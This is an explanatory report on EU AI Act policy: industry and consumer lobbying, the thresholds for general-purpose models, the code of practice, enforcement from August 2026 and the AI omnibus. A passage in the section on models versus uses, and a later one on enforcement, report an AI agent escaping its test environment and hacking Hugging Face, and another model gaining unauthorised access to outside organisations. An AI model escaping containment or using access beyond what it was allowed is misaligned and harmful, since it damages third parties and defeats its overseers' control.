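
On 29 September, before the paper appeared, about 15 trade associations, including BSA and CCIA, asked negotiators to focus on high-risk uses and not to put strict requirements on general-purpose systems, as reported in Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). In late November they had a specific proposal to respond to.

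DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the digital industry in Brussels, and 32 other associations published *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* on 23 November 2023. They supported moves by member states to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. They argued that "high impact" could not be measured in a model, and that companies should be free to divide responsibilities by agreement among themselves. Such agreements would suit two firms of similar size better than a start-up negotiating with Google. The associations also said that only 8% of European companies used AI, against an EU target of 75% by 2030.

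Four days later, BSA, CCIA, DOT Europe and three other associations released the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). They objected that the criteria for "high impact" models had no clear link to the risk of the systems built on them. They wrote that any technical measure should reflect scientific consensus and follow consultation with industry, academics and civil society. The associations wanted the Act to set up a formal mechanism for model providers to share information about capabilities and limitations with deployers, but they opposed new copyright requirements, partly because nobody had assessed their impact.

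The German AI Association represents more than 400 companies on both sides of this exchange. Some develop models, while many more use them. In its statement of 30 November, the association agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on applications, and opposed a special tier for models with "systemic risk" (German AI Association, 2023). But it warned that a company using a poorly documented model in a high-risk product would face a liability it could not manage. Weak documentation might even strengthen the market leaders, because large developers could offer to cover their customers' legal costs and smaller European ones could not. The association therefore supported a short, clearly defined list of minimum duties that developers would owe to companies building on their models.

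The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a network of about 45,000 small technology companies, went further and wanted binding duties on the largest model developers. Its earlier statement, *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, explained that a small company renting access to a large model cannot see the training data, write full technical documentation or guarantee the model's accuracy. If the law required all of this from the small company, it might be unable to comply however much it spent.

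In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published shortly before the final trilogue, the Alliance welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized developers. It wanted "large, dominant" providers to undergo third-party assessment, and proposed to identify them by computing power, end users and business users, measures that Google had called unsuitable. The Alliance agreed with BEUC that large developers needed binding rules, but BEUC objected to lighter rules for small ones.

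After the December deal, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance welcomed the strict rules for the largest models, which it thought would cover only three American companies. Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, called the Act "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse", but expected high compliance costs (Clark, 2024). By March 2025, Mensch considered the rules "workable" and no longer Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025).

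### Did lobbying decide the outcome?

Corporate Europe Observatory argued in November 2023 that large technology companies had used privileged access to weaken the Act. It counted 97 meetings on AI that year between senior Commission officials and outside groups. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, including ten with Google, while 12 were with civil society and one was with academics or research institutes. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with industry. Industry's share was two-thirds, up from 56% in 2019–2022, while civil society's was about one in ten.

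Corporate Europe Observatory counted Parliament meetings using records that the website Parltrack had collected on 12 October 2023. It included meetings whose records mentioned AI in the title or related field, and classified the visitors from public information. This method leaves out unregistered meetings and those with vague titles. The total covers meetings on any aspect of AI, most of which (225) took place before Parliament's vote in June, so it does not measure lobbying on foundation models during the trilogues. The group does not explain its method for the Commission figures in the same detail.

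The counts are good evidence of unequal access, but they don't measure what the meetings achieved, since officials may meet a company and then reject its request. "Industry" also includes both Google and small companies that wanted Google regulated. Comparing what companies asked for with what lawmakers did is more useful. Parliament's final text left out the amendment that OpenAI opposed in 2022, and Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." But OpenAI was not the amendment's only opponent, as the MEP Axel Voss criticised a similar proposal for making harmless activities high-risk. Parliament also went on to adopt Article 28b, and the final Act kept both a copyright summary and a computing threshold, against the wishes of several large companies.

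Some forms of influence do not appear in meeting records. Cédric O was a French government minister before he advised Mistral and helped start the open letter. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance accused large technology companies of using "shell organisations" that claimed to represent start-ups. Microsoft's paper of 13 October discussed a tier for the most capable models four days before the public learned of the plan. Corporate Europe Observatory took this as proof that Microsoft had inside knowledge.

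OpenAI told Perrigo that it had sent its white paper at the request of policymakers, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. More generally, technology companies say that lobbying helps lawmakers understand complex markets, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Lawmakers needed technical advice in 2023, when few organisations outside the leading companies had experience of building the largest models. But those companies also had the most to lose from strict rules, which was a reason to seek independent advice as well.

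The digital industry's declared lobbying budgets have since grown, from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives €73 million, but only for the sector's 23 biggest spenders. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. These sums are self-reported and cover all EU lobbying, not just AI. LobbyControl suspects that some companies declare too little, but it also found at least 16 entries across all industries that looked implausibly high.

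Access to EU policymakers has also remained uneven. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports a Financial Times count of meetings with them since the 2024 election. Google had 302, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any European company. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) cites a separate analysis of Commission meetings from 2025 to September 2026, in which American companies across all industries averaged 5.5 meetings each and European companies 2.4.

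## Where the two sides part, and what the law and the evidence show

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply a year later. Industry lost the argument over whether the law should regulate these models at all, but had more success in limiting the requirements.

### Models or uses

The adopted Act regulates both. Systems for hiring or credit scoring fall under the high-risk rules, much as the Commission proposed in 2021. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model also has four duties, however its customers use the model:

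- to document how it built and tested the model, and show this to the authorities on request;
- to tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the training content.

Most open-source developers are exempt from the first two. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language.

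These duties help the software house with the recruitment tool, because it can now demand information that the 2021 proposal did not require its supplier to share. They do less for someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash. Parliament's Article 28b would have required every developer to reduce foreseeable risks, but the adopted duties for ordinary models cover documentation and copyright.

Compliance has also been patchy. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers published a summary of their training data with little detail, or none at all. In August 2026 the Commission formally asked more than 30 AI companies how they were complying with the copyright rules.

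*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes two incidents from the summer of 2026 that are relevant to industry's claim that the risks lie in use. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In neither case had a customer put the model to a high-risk use, so rules for particular uses would not have prevented either incident. The rules for models may not cover them either. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents.

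### All models or only the largest

The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft, and evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would need about 12 days. Developers estimate the total for a language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. Trained on 20 trillion tokens, the same model would come to 1.2 × 10^25 and fall into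 the top tier.

A provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can add a smaller model to the systemic-risk tier. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that this advisory panel can start the process by issuing an alert backed by a simple majority of its members. The criteria for adding a model include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users.

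In 2025 CCIA called for a higher threshold. Computing power gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including some that are no longer among the most capable. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold of 10^25 operations. But the threshold can miss capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, which rivalled leading American models in early 2025, on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. These figures imply that training the underlying model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

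Google predicted both problems in 2023. Raising the threshold would solve only the first and make the second worse, which is a good reason to keep the Commission's power to designate smaller models. BEUC would still object to lighter rules for small developers, whatever the threshold.

### Outside checks or self-assessment

On 9 December 2023, the day after the political deal, BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023) called the result "underwhelming". It said the Act did not require independent third-party audits of models such as the one behind ChatGPT and provided too little transparency for public scrutiny. Pachl also criticised "an over-reliance on companies' goodwill to self-regulate".

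This was accurate about audits, since providers in the top tier may test their own models. The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which providers may sign to show that they comply with the binding duties. Independent chairs drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, organised the work.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argues that the drafting favoured large technology companies. Nearly 400 organisations took part, but only model providers were invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Almost half of the companies reportedly invited were American. Other participants had to submit questions in advance through an app and could not unmute themselves in meetings. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other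 stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but they had less access to the people writing the text.

The investigation also compared lobby papers with successive drafts. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" be moved from the risks that providers must assess to those they may consider. The third draft, of March 2025, included that change. It also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other companies' datasets with one to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. The identical wording is strong evidence that the two companies coordinated. The timing suggests that they had influence, but there may have been other reasons for the changes.

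BEUC took part throughout and was less critical of the process. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), BEUC thanked the chairs for their openness and for a workshop with civil society on 24 March. A participant from the rights group Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that by then the organisers would accept only minor changes. BEUC still found "significant shortcomings" in the draft, mainly in transparency and in the list of systemic risks. It accepted that the code could not go beyond the Act but thought the Act left room for a stricter code.

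The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Signatories with models in the top tier must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to this mandatory list, but signatories must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights.

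The code is stricter than the Act on outside checks. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their top-tier models. They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception deals with a concern of Google's, which opposed compulsory external testing in 2023 partly because there were too few testers. But the provider chooses the evaluator and is the first to judge whether an exception applies, so the commitment falls short of an independent audit.

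OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had called an earlier draft "regulatory overreach", refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the law and has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

The Commission can also have independent experts evaluate a model. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026, described in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how the Commission gets access to the model and appoints the experts. But BEUC wanted a check that did not depend on a regulator first deciding to investigate.

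### What the €300,000 figure counts

In November 2023 DIGITALEUROPE wrote that a company with 50 employees could pay "well over €300,000" in compliance costs to put a single AI product on the market. It attributed the figure to "the Commission's own data" and cited page 153 of a study that consultants prepared for the 2021 impact assessment.

The study estimated the cost of meeting the high-risk requirements. The largest item for a small company is a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests and monitors its products. The study put the cost of setting one up from nothing at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Meeting the other requirements, such as those on data, documentation and human oversight, would add about €29,000 for a typical product. Compliance for the first product would therefore cost about €222,000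 to €359,000. DIGITALEUROPE probably reached its figure in a similar way, using the top of the range.

Most of this cost is one-off. A second product would cost much less, and so would a first product from a company that already had a quality management system, as medical device makers do. A company whose product was not high-risk would pay none of this cost.

The consultants' figure does not cover foundation models, because the 2021 proposal contained no duties for them. Yet DIGITALEUROPE went on to write "This is why we support" limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency. The figure is a reason to help small companies comply with the high-risk rules. If anything, it supports the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's case for duties on the large developers whose documentation small companies need.

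### What became of the 2023 demands

| Who asked | Demand | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BEUC | Binding rules for all generative AI | Partly met: basic duties for all general-purpose models, risk duties only for the top tier |
| BEUC | No lighter rules for small developers | Rejected |
| vzbv | Independent experts without industry ties | Not in the Act; the code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
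| BEUC | Right to complain to an authority | Won, but without a separate right to take the authority to court |
| BEUC | Collective redress | Won |
| BEUC | Explanation of decisions | Won for most high-risk uses |
| Trade associations | Rules for uses, not models | Rejected |
| DIGITALEUROPE | No "high-impact" tier | Rejected |
| France, Germany, Italy | Codes of conduct without initial sanctions | Rejected: the code supports binding duties, backed by fines |
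| Google | No compulsory external testing | Met in the Act, mostly not in the code |
| Google, Microsoft, Meta | No disclosure of copyrighted training data | Rejected: providers must publish a summary |

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules for models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks and impose fines. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

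The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions to developers of the most advanced models covered protection against theft, monitoring after release and outside evaluators' access. The question of access is close to BEUC's 2023 complaint. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

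In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacking incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, according to Constantin, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed the requests without naming the companies.

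In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission appeared to have done none of these things and to have fined no one under the model rules. Four months is a short time for such a case, so this is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

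Staffing may limit what the European Commission's AI Office can do. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

Consumers can now use the complaint right that BEUC won, but whom they complain to depends on the product. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes an online tool for complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises. These include chatbots whose provider also developed the model, such as ChatGPT. A user could report that such a chatbot manipulates people or hides that it is a machine. Complaints about the duties on the model itself go through a separate channel, which is for companies that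 build on the model.

National authorities handle most other chatbots, such as a companion app built on another company's model. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be the contact point. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The AI omnibus

In July 2025, more than 40 European executives signed an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years, including the duties on general-purpose models and the high-risk rules. Mensch, who had called the rules "workable" four months earlier, was one of the signatories. Civil society organisations replied with a letter opposing any delay, and the Commission at first ruled one out.

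In November 2025, however, it proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. The technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The result, the AI omnibus, became law in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, its main changes to the high-risk rules are:

- Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools, have until 2 December 2027 to comply instead of 2 August 2026.
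- High-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before.
- AI in machinery moves largely out of the Act and into the separate law on machinery.
- Companies somewhat too large to count as small or medium-sized get some of the same relief, including simpler documentation.

The omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models, including the 10^25 threshold and the date enforcement began. The executives therefore got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems but none for models. New chatbots and image generators also had to meet the transparency rules from 2 August 2026, as planned.

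Three other changes do affect generative AI. Providers of systems already on the market got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their systems' output in machine-readable form. The AI Office became solely responsible for supervising most systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, which is why it now supervises ChatGPT. From 2 December 2026, the omnibus also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

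The ban targets a harmful use but can also cover general-purpose products. It applies to a provider that offers an app for "undressing" people in photographs. It also applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of how a system works and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent them. The provider of an image generator can therefore break the law without intending this use. The ban fits Mensch's view that the companies that build applications should make them safe, but they cannot avoid responsibility by describing their product as a general tool.

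In *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), BEUC welcomed the ban as "long overdue" and linked it to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users of the social network X had used Grok to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children. But BEUC considered the omnibus a setback overall, because people would go on dealing with hiring and credit-scoring systems whose makers did not yet have to prove them safe. In *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), BEUC also objected that the Commission could later narrow some obligations through secondary legislation.

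In its response to the original proposal, *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), BEUC opposed the relief for larger companies on much the same grounds as it had opposed size-based rules in 2023. In the same paper, it supported more powers for the AI Office but warned that without enough staff "one bottleneck" would replace another.

Many businesses were dissatisfied too. In July 2026 Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, said that efforts to reduce burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of technical talks (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). He was speaking about the Commission's whole simplification programme, which includes about a dozen such laws, so his remark is only indirect evidence of what industry thinks of the AI omnibus.

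The next dispute is over a separate proposal to amend the GDPR so that companies could rely on their "legitimate interest", instead of people's consent, to develop and train AI with personal data. BEUC opposes this because it expects that people would find it harder to learn how companies use their data and to challenge violations. The change would also bear on whether training like OpenAI's is lawful, a question the Court of Rome left open.
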